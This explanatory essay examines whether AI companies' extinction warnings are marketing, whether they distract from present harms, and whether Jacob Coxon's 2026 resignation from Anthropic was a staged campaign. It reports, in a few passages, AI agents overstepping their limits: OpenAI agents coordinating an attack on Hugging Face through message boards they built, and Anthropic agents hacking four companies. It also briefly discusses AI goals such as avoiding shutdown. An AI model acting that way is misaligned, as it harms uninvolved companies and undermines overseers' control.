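Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, gives the example of software that supposedly reads people's emotions from their faces. Companies sell it although research has repeatedly contradicted the theory behind it. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. His worry might lead to a ban on using the software at protests, but it would also support the manufacturers' claim that the software works, and employers could go on using it to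 judge job applicants. Sharma would rather critics point out that it does not work.

Vinsel's word has since changed meaning. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses it for exaggerated self-criticism that technology companies use to promote their own power. Jones accuses the companies of promoting themselves on purpose, whereas Merkley had nothing to sell and was helping the manufacturers by accident. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies the word to Coxon and Evan Hubinger but does not doubt that they believe what they say.

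In either sense, the word fits only if the claims are inflated. Emotion-reading software was a good target because the evidence against it was strong. Seymour tries to show that claims about dangerous AI are inflated too, by arguing that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He says researchers may describe its behaviour as if it had goals, but are wrong to treat those goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as avoiding a shutdown. The argument is serious, but it does not settle whether a system without desires can do great damage. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), he thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did what OpenAI had set them up to do, because OpenAI had given them tools and loosened their restrictions. That may explain how they were able to attack, but they still attacked a real company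 that was not part of the test.

### Why tobacco companies did the opposite

Kayser-Bril contrasts AI companies with earlier industries that faced regulation. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries copied them. The nuclear industry has always played down the risk or scale of a reactor accident. AI executives, however, volunteer that their products might end civilisation. Kayser-Bril considers this a new strategy, though he doubts that anyone agreed on it in a secret meeting. He thinks the executives more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

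The same history can support the opposite conclusion, that danger does not make products more attractive. Reactor manufacturers did not advertise the risk of meltdowns, presumably because they expected fear to lose them customers and permits. The sales argument is stronger for AI in one way, because cigarettes harm the person who smokes them, whereas the extinction warnings mostly concern future models. A customer can be afraid of what AI will become and still use today's chatbot without worrying.

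A dangerous technology is also not necessarily a commercially valuable one. A virus can be deadly and worth nothing to a business, and an AI agent that ignores its instructions is a bad office assistant. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. Other commercials he describes show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. AI companies' advertising therefore tends to make the product look useful and friendly. A defender of the sales argument could reply that these commercials are for consumers and the warnings impress investors.

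Investors have a reason to react differently from customers, since they are paying for future profits. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 5% chance of building a technology worth $20 trillion and will otherwise be worth $500 billion. The company's expected value to him is $1.475 trillion. A warning then persuades him that the chance is 10%, but that the technology, if built, has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster that leaves him with nothing. The expected value rises to $2.25 trillion, so he would pay more for the shares even though he takes the danger seriously.

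But the warning may also persuade him that governments will step in. If he expects them to block the technology in half of the cases where it would have succeeded, leaving the company with its ordinary value of $500 billion, his estimate falls to about $1.37 trillion, less than before he heard the warning. These invented numbers illustrate how fear can push a valuation either way, depending on whether investors hear mainly about the technology's power or about how governments are likely to respond.

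### Two models too dangerous to release

AI companies have sometimes withheld a model, saying it was too risky to release. Sceptics may suspect that this advertises the model better than anything else could.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text with several fairly coherent paragraphs. It released a much smaller version but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and in August two researchers from Brown University released a copy they had trained themselves. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

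The immediate danger was therefore much smaller than the headlines implied, although the underlying worry was reasonable, since later models did make fluent spam and propaganda very cheap to produce. OpenAI gained a great deal of publicity. It had no commercial product at the time, but it was looking for money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. There is no evidence that the warning helped win that investment, and Microsoft may instead have been impressed by the text the model wrote.

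In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was skilled at finding weaknesses in software. t3n's *Superintelligenz oder Hype?* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the model was better at this than most security experts. The article presents the claim as an example of the hype that Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru warn against.

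Outsiders can check a claim like this more easily than a prediction of extinction, since the people who maintain a program can confirm whether a reported flaw exists. Events later in the year also made the general worry harder to dismiss. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts that Anthropic disclosed its agents had hacked four other companies, and that some 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face through message boards they had built. These incidents show that AI agents could break into real computer systems when nobody wanted them to, though they do not prove that Mythos Preview was better than most experts.

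Withholding the model could make Anthropic appear both powerful and careful, the combination the Mint commentary describes. Anthropic also gave up revenue from public access. That loss would be small if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone anyway, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it did. Neither company had warned that the model it withheld might cause human extinction. At most, the two cases show that a company can attract attention by calling a product dangerous. The danger was far more immediate in the second case than in the first.

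### Is there evidence that fear sells?

No study appears to measure whether warnings of extinction increase sales of AI or investment in it. Critics usually point out that the warnings and the money grew together. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, accept that they did, citing a report that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that the warnings caused the growth, and they offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT both attracted investors to AI and made more people worry about where AI was heading.

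Money can also produce hype. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Hendrix (2026) introduces a group of researchers building a field they call "Hype Studies". He observes that the huge investments in AI both require hype and increase it. A company that has spent billions has to keep telling investors that something momentous is coming, whether or not that story first attracted them.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes closest to a direct test, though the researchers designed its experiments to answer a different question. Participants who read headlines about existential risk then rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. This modestly supports the idea that warnings make AI seem more powerful, at least in its capacity for destruction. In one experiment,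 the researchers also asked how powerful AI seemed in general, but the main article reports no result for that question. They did not ask whether participants would pay more for AI or buy shares in an AI company.

A fairly cheap experiment could test the rest of the argument. A researcher could show one group of business managers a warning of extinction and another group an ordinary report of what the same model can do, then ask both how much they would pay for the model. The comparison matters because a warning that sold the model no better than a plain description would not be worth its drawbacks. Share prices would be harder to use, since warnings often come out in the same weeks as new models and financial results.

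Some critics of the industry also consider the sales argument inadequate. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, argue that dismissing AI as a scam, or its doomsayers as advertisers, explains far too little of what the technology is already doing to jobs and politics. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* warns left-leaning readers against reflexively rejecting Coxon's claims. Marcus, a well-known sceptic of the industry, thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but found his account of the two companies disconcerting and plausible.

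### What fear costs the companies

Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that if the warnings were a marketing campaign, it was "a massive failure". Americans already disliked AI, and politicians responded to the September warnings by calling for hearings and pauses in data centre construction. The companies needed to grow quickly at the time to justify their valuations and prepare for their share listings.

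This shows that the warnings could be expensive, but not that they cost more than they brought in. People also dislike AI because of electricity bills and lost jobs, and nobody has measured how much of the hostility comes from talk of extinction. Even a net loss would not show that the warnings were sincere, since an insincere campaign can also fail.

A government can order a company to suspend a model, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026, and the company earns nothing from the model while it is suspended. A firm that keeps describing its products as dangerous makes such an order easier to defend, whatever the government's real reasons.

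An AI company that sells shares to the public also takes on a legal risk, because American securities law requires it to describe the important risks to its business. If its own researchers publicly put the chance of human extinction above 10%, its lawyers will find it hard to leave the subject out, and shareholders who later lose money may sue over anything the company played down. Investors are used to long lists of unlikely disasters in these disclosures, so one more may not frighten them. The disclosures are still worth comparing with the public warnings, because a company has less freedom to exaggerate in either direction when it can be sued for misleading investors.

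### Whether the future crowds out the present

Critics who think the warnings are a distraction care less about sales than about what regulators and the public neglect. *Nature* argued in a June 2023 editorial that people should stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Three years later, Seymour listed some of the problems he thought people were overlooking: employers can use the threat of automation to hold down wages even when machines cannot yet do the work, data centres use vast amounts of water and energy, and criminals can use poorly protected systems for fraud and blackmail. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that if regulation is built around a fantasy of the future, "we lose sight of where the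 real power lies", as Prospect quotes him.

Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in premises so that they can check each one. On their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate the public discussion of AI policy and argue for self-regulation.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
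4. Political leaders concentrate their laws on AI that does not exist yet.

Another premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows logically from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

The argument for the first effect lacks evidence that the warnings caused the investment. Even if they did, some of the extra money could pay for work on present problems. The second effect is partly real, since executives are prominent in the debate. But tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually while playing down the risks, so wealth and power explain executives' prominence better than talk of extinction does. Many academics and others with no company to protect also signed the 2023 statement.

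Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the third effect. They note that when Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. This part of their reply is weak, because a company can respond to an embarrassing fault, silence its staff and still prefer to talk about the distant future when it meets politicians.

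Their case against the fourth effect rests on the record of legislation. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. He later signed the milder SB 53, so the veto no longer looks like settled opposition to regulating catastrophic risk, but the deepfake bills show that talk of extinction had not stopped him from addressing present harms.

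Attention to one danger does not always come at the expense of another, so these effects do not necessarily amount to distraction. A law that requires companies to test their models and report accidents can help with both present and future harms. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, a developer who spends time removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent a loss of control. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but do not call it false. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. That is a reason to check their examples, though it does not affect the logic of their argument.

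Swoboda and colleagues also examine a related argument, that AI can only become an existential risk through ordinary human failings such as carelessness, greed and bad regulation. On this view, society already has good reasons to correct those failings, so it need not spend much on superintelligence scenarios. They reply that someone may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most, and that if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the advice to correct human failings is too general to act on.

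### What happens to people who read the warnings

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument on members of the public. In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited through the paid survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

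The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter if it happened.

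If the distraction argument were right about ordinary readers, the group that read about extinction should have cared less about present harms than the control group. The results do not show this consistently:

| What participants rated after reading about extinction | First result | Result in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | Up 0.28 | Up 0.25 |
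| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not significant after correction | No clear change |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, just short of significance after correction | No clear change |

The first results for capability come from the first experiment, and those for likelihood and impact from the second. "Correction" means adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested, because testing many will produce some apparent effects by chance. Only the 0.42-point fall in the impact of immediate harm fits the distraction argument, and it did not recur in the third experiment. In every group of that experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

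Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* uses the experiments to argue that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. The capability ratings in the first experiment suggest this, but the result in the third was weaker, so the claim is less certain than the finding that the headlines did not consistently distract people.

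A more basic limit of the experiments is that participants can rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. A legislator who spends a hearing on superintelligence cannot spend the same hours on discrimination in hiring, and editors and foundations face similar limits on front-page space and money. Reading five headlines in one sitting also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the findings as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

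There is little evidence on whether talk of extinction has distracted institutions from present harms. Kayser-Bril points out that official documents on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society, whereas European leaders were talking about extinction by 2023. This shows that extinction reached the agenda, but not that it displaced present harms. ChatGPT's arrival in between also gave politicians reason to discuss every kind of AI risk more often. Testing for distraction would require comparing how hearings, grants and news coverage were divided between the two subjects before and after the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues cite a rise in the total number of laws or articles about present harms as reassurance, but the share devoted to those harms could still have fallen.

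Journalists' choice of experts may matter as much as their choice of subject. Bender complains that the news treats people inside the industry as authorities, whether they promise miracles or predict disaster, and puts their critics in a "sceptics box". Readers of such coverage might stay as worried about discrimination as before but hear less from the people who study it, a possibility Hoes and Gilardi did not test.

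Talk of extinction may also fail to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced sustained political mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. They wrote before Coxon's post reached its enormous audience, so their view may need revising. The Nation cited the summer's hacking incidents and Coxon's warning as reasons to regulate AI companies aggressively, which is the opposite of what a company trying to distract regulators would want.

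## Was the alarm of September 2026 an organised campaign?

Some critics go further and claim that somebody staged the alarm. They usually mean Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, which many of them call a psyop.

A military psyop can carry a true message, since a leaflet telling soldiers that they are surrounded works best when they are. And if every planned attempt to influence people counts as a psyop, then so do product launches and charity appeals. The charge becomes testable only when the accuser says who did the planning, what the planner did before the evening of 8 September, and what he hid. It then splits into four claims:

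- Coxon did not believe his own warning.
- Someone arranged the publicity in advance.
- Donors who want AI slowed down paid for the publicity.
- Anthropic directed it.

These would leave different traces, such as private messages, interview bookings, invoices or instructions from a manager. Proof of one claim would not prove the others, because a sincere person can hire a publicist, and a donor can pay for a publicist without telling Anthropic.

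### The evening of 8 September

Coxon was a 27-year-old British mathematician who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text and code. Few people outside the companies had heard of him.

According to Amuse on X, which gives the accusers' most detailed timeline, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about the resignation at 7:46 pm US Eastern time, and Coxon posted his thread on X at 8:04 pm. Gizmodo, which does not question Coxon's motives, also noted that he had given the newspaper the story before he posted.

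Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises the Journal's article. Coxon said that colleagues in the industry now used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" to describe the approach to models that can improve themselves, and that matters could be out of control by the end of the following year. He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and thought its efforts were sincere, but he no longer believed any company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

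Coxon's thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates at length, was harsher. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks, and that people at Anthropic understood them but raced anyway because they expected everyone else to behave irresponsibly. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. He was hopeful about pacing agreements between American laboratories, but thought that preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

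Evan Hubinger of Anthropic endorsed the thread 83 minutes after it appeared, according to Amuse on X. In the reply that contained his estimate of more than 10%, he also confirmed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes a less famous part of the reply, in which Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was doing its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Stanciuc dates the reply to the day after the resignation. The two accounts are compatible, because 9:27 pm in New York was already early on 9 September in Europe.

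*Scoop*, Mills's (2026) interview with Coxon for Axios, reported that the thread had more than 115 million views by the following evening. Amuse on X puts it at 123 million after 24 hours, and Asianet Newsable gave more than 170 million later that month. X counts views, not people, so fewer people saw the thread than these numbers suggest, but nobody disputes that the audience was enormous.

Politicians reacted within a day. Five days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place. Sanders cited Coxon in support of the bill on the morning of 9 September, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois followed 42 minutes later. *INVESTIGATION*, published by the student newspaper the Stanford Review, counts 27 members of Congress who reposted the thread. Even David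 Sacks, the best-known of the accusers, said he did not think Sanders had planned any of this. Sanders already had a bill to promote, which gave him good reason to cite a warning that millions of people had just read.

Coxon told Mills that he had worked at Anthropic for four months, whereas Sacks had heard estimates between six weeks and three months. The difference matters little for the dispute, since even four months is short enough to make people wonder why he joined.

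### Was the publicity planned?

Sacks made his case on the All-In podcast. Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) includes a French translation of what appear to be his remarks. He pointed out that Coxon's account had almost no followers and no earlier posts, or none that Coxon had left up. He thought a major newspaper would not normally cover a fairly junior employee's departure in this way. He took the 18-minute gap as proof that the Journal had the story under embargo, meaning its reporters had received it early and promised to hold it until an agreed time. Coxon had also asked to appear on the podcast, then cancelled on the morning of the recording.

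Sacks's other main evidence was who shared the thread first. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates who funds nonprofits, had found that three prominent advocates quoted it within 15 minutes. They were Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which lobbies for state AI laws; Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which seeks federal ones; and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of how AI might develop. Kokotajlo's interview with Joe Rogan, in which he described the danger in much the same words, was circulating at the same time. The fourteenth person to quote the thread worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026) reported Thayer's allegations on the conservative site Townhall two days after the resignation.

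Coxon's account explains much of this. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Some of those people then spread his statements. The early posts are good evidence that advocates knew about the thread beforehand, but much weaker evidence of a plot, since people who knew about it merely as friends would have behaved the same way.

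The similar wording is even weaker evidence of an organised campaign. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Coxon noticed when he left. Since at least 2023, people in the field have also been saying that AI could kill everyone. As for the cancelled interview, Coxon may have feared hard questions from Sacks, but he did appear on Fox News. When host Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, Coxon answered, "Not at all."

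That answer came into question on 24 September, when the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon on media appearances. According to Asianet Newsable's summary, two people familiar with the matter had spoken to Pirate Wires, and its reporter had seen an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. The firm did not publicly list him as a client. Neither he nor the firm immediately answered Pirate Wires' questions.

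Pirate Wires made a stronger allegation in its own post on X, which a reader copied to a conservative forum as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026). A source with "direct knowledge" said that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate of stopping AI development, before Coxon went public, and that these overlapped with his announcement. Coxon might well have asked a publicist to handle the calls after his post reached a hundred million people, and an email about an interview on 9 September is consistent with that. But if the firm was already booking Soares to coincide with the thread, it must have known about the thread in advance and planned around it. This allegation rests on one anonymous source.

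The firm's past clients include both Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Timnit Gebru, who regards such talk as hype. So the firm's involvement shows that Coxon had professional help, but it is weaker evidence of who wanted him to have it.

On a generous reading, Coxon thought Baier was asking only about his decision to resign and the text of the thread, both of which could have been his alone. But by his own account he had taken advice from people in AI safety, and a franker answer would have mentioned them. If Pirate Wires is right about the bookings, what he told Fox's viewers was misleading.

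Planning still doesn't explain the size of the response. Similar posts by Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma drew far smaller audiences, although many of the same groups and donors were already active. Coxon had a newspaper exclusive, but he also wrote weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) lists early reactions from the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the writer Alex Berenson and the left-wing commentator Krystal Ball. They agree on little else, and none works for an AI safety group.

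Obsolete argues that no astroturf campaign could produce over 100 million views in a day, because otherwise the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a fair point about the limits of paid promotion, but organised advocates may still have promoted the thread at first, before a worried public spread it further.

### The donors

The accusers' evidence about money begins with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest donors to work on AI risk. According to Amuse on X, the philanthropic fund associated with him recommended these grants:

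| Recipient | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Encode AI | 2025 | $516,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | 2025 | $1.635 million |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | More than $2 million |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | $505,000 |

Calvin and Kokotajlo work for two of these organisations. Wildeford works for the AI Policy Network, and the newsletter does not explain how the network is related to the AI Policy Institute. The newsletter concedes, "No document shows Tallinn directing a post."

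A grant made in 2025 could not have been payment for publicizing a resignation that nobody had yet planned. It could have paid for staff who follow the subject all day and promote any news that helps their cause, and in that looser sense donors did pay for some of the attention. The same is true of most advocacy. If a cancer charity's staff share a doctor's warning about cigarettes within ten minutes, the charity's donors have helped spread the warning without arranging it.

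Other evidence concerns Coxon's own connections to effective altruism, which *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) traces back to before he worked in AI. Goertzel is an AI researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London residential college for people interested in technology and politics, which had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip", because the records naming each recipient no longer seem to be public.

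A scholarship of about $20,000 four years before Coxon resigned is poor evidence that anyone paid him to do so, but it does show that he already had ties to the movement. Goertzel thinks the press left out this background and so made a man who had long feared AI look like a programmer suddenly frightened by his own work.

The Stanford Review extends the charge to the whole summer, alleging that effective altruists used the Hugging Face attack, the employees' July letter and Coxon's resignation to build support for a slowdown. Its strongest finding is that Encode AI and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, gave the letter organisational support. Much of its other evidence consists of personal connections: accounts on the movement's online forum, former employers, a marriage, a shared flat and a past relationship.

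Connections of this kind are easy to find in a small field. Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI risk and that each knows 50 of the others, chosen at random. Any two of them will share 2.5 acquaintances on average, and the chance that they share at least one is over 90%. An investigator will therefore find links between nearly any two people, whether or not they have ever planned anything together. A dated message or payment concerning the event in question would distinguish a campaign from a social circle.

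The Stanford Review's larger story also depends on the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's own agents carried out. Advocates used the attack but did not cause it, and people who had warned about such an event for years would have drawn attention to it even if nobody had coordinated them.

Critics made an earlier version of the charge about donors in 2023. That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices. Such funding may well affect which risks legislators hear about, and it is better documented than any influence on Coxon's thread. But it pays for expertise over several years, which is different from staging an event.

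### Did Anthropic direct it?

The claim that Anthropic was behind the resignation connects the psyop charge to the theory of regulatory capture. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, worth $124 million, in 2021, and his fund supports groups that promoted the thread. Four days after the thread, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. The Stanford Review adds that Anthropic had donated to the campaigns of Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, two congressmen who introduced AI safety bills in July, and was Obernolte's largest contributor.

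An early investor does not run the company, and a donor with shares in Anthropic could lose money if the public turns against it. The donations to Obernolte look less sinister because his bill gives regulators more power than the draft Anthropic later circulated in Congress. If Anthropic was trying to buy legislation, the bill was stricter than it wanted.

The timing of Amodei's essay fits both a plan and an executive responding to the biggest news about his company in years. He had asked for mandatory testing in June, and the employees' letter had proposed pacing in July. Coxon's thread made the subject more urgent but did not introduce a new policy.

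The main problem with this claim is the content of the thread. Shortly before Anthropic hoped to sell shares to the public, Coxon told a vast audience that the company was acting irresponsibly. Hubinger then said that it had no plan for solving the central problem. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for corporate communications staff, treats the episode as a company losing control of its own story, and says that the public agreement of Coxon's former colleagues did Anthropic more damage than his departure. According to Reporter.gr, Anthropic had no immediate comment on the resignation, which would be odd if the company had arranged it.

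Amuse on X replies that Anthropic never disavowed Hubinger, so his personal estimate began to look like the company's. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, one of Sacks's co-hosts, suggested a simpler reason: management cannot disavow Hubinger because a large faction inside the company agrees with him. The newsletter thinks this is probably correct. Amodei later said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. On this account, Anthropic tolerated the alarm because many of its people share it. The company could still benefit from the alarm later, but that would not prove it had caused the alarm.

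### Did Coxon mean it?

Very little of the accusers' evidence concerns Coxon's beliefs, and using a publicist to book interviews is not evidence of dishonesty. Goertzel, who alleges a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy", also writes that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Amuse on X grants that plenty of the researchers are probably sincere. Asianet Newsable points out that the Pirate Wires report does not establish that Coxon made up his warnings.

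Sacks suggested, more aggressively, that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to leave in this way. Goertzel's version cites 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service that has long advised people to take jobs at the leading laboratories and change them from within. The profile in Hindustan Times gives some evidence against this idea. Coxon was not known at OpenAI for talking about safety, and when a friend argued that pretraining was dangerous and urged him to do something else, he stayed. He said he had assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. This doesn't rule the suggestion out, because a patient infiltrator might also have kept quiet.

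But someone who infiltrated two companies for years in order to raise the alarm would presumably believe the danger was real. The suggestion that Coxon was an infiltrator weakens his value as a witness more than it casts doubt on his sincerity. If he first met the idea of dangerous AI at school, in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as the profile reports, then he did not arrive at his fear independently inside a laboratory.

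Coxon also rejects the label of whistleblower and says he only repeated in public what researchers say in private. When *Wired* asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he replied, "No, not yet." He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. Sacks is right that Coxon published no data or internal documents, and that is a good reason not to treat the thread as proof of the danger. Coxon could still have been sincere in his forecast.

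The thread's central factual claim was that AI researchers privately believe the technology could kill everyone. If Coxon misled Baier about his publicity, readers have some reason to doubt his word on this too. But Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and had no obvious need to say so, confirmed the claim under his own name. His reply does not show how many others agree.

| Claim | Strongest evidence for it | What could settle it |
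|---|---|---|
| Coxon did not believe the warning | His misleading answer on Fox News, which concerned his publicity | Private messages in which he dismisses the danger |
| Someone arranged the publicity | The Journal's exclusive, the early posts and the reported bookings | The date on which DEY. started work, and messages between Coxon and the advocates |
| Allied donors paid for it | Grants to groups that promoted the thread | An invoice for the campaign, showing who paid |
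| Anthropic directed it | Tallinn's investment and the timing of Amodei's essay | Instructions from Anthropic's management to Coxon or Hubinger |

Coxon very likely planned his announcement with other people's help. The evidence does not show that donors paid for the campaign or that Anthropic directed it, and it gives almost no support to the claim that he was pretending.

### Hidden sponsors on the other side

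Coxon's thread does not fit the charge of astroturfing well, because most of the people who promoted it did so openly. Calvin, Wildeford and Kokotajlo posted under their own names and work openly for groups that campaign on AI. The reported role of DEY. comes closer to concealment, because Coxon denied having such help. Earlier, in the spring of 2026, reporters uncovered clearer cases among opponents of AI regulation.

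One campaign involved Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, the super PAC that favours light federal rules. The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of it when a marketing agency invited her to take part. *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, reproduces parts of her report for *Wired*. Agencies offered influencers sums such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. In a sample script, the speaker says she has "just learned" that China is trying to beat the United States and might obtain her children's personal data.

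Two influencers who post about family life published videos in favour of American AI, one of them to 412,000 followers. They labelled the videos as advertisements but did not name the advertiser. The organisation started with left-leaning women who post about family and daily life, and a briefing document shows it also wanted left-leaning political commentators. Viewers would have heard an industry group's argument from someone they trusted and had no reason to connect with the industry. The argument about China might still be right, as might Coxon's warning, regardless of who booked his interviews.

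In another case, Calvin received an email in April from a "Michael Chen", who claimed to report for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the message came from a generic address, offered only a written interview with loaded questions, and gave the title of an article Chen had supposedly not yet written. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies.

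Johnston concluded that software had written the email and that the reporter did not exist. The site had published 94 articles since late December, and a detection tool classed 69% of them as wholly machine-generated and another 28% as partly so. Such tools make mistakes, but the site's public code supported the result. The Tom's Hardware article *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes an internal dashboard with a button to generate a draft and a system that collects quotations through automated interviews. The site published 42 articles that its own AI reviewer had marked as needing revision.

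The site's reported link to Leading the Future, a super PAC, runs through several firms. People had shared the site's articles only four times on X, and about half of that activity came from Patrick Hynes, who heads the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs. Novus lists the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. This chain of connections alone would be no better as evidence than the Stanford Review's, since a shared client does not prove a shared plan. But according to Obsolete, Leading the Future then responded that a contractor appeared to have used the platform without the super PAC's knowledge, and that it had ended the contractor's engagement. OpenAI, whose president is one of the super PAC's largest donors, says it has given no funding or other support to Leading the Future or Build American AI.

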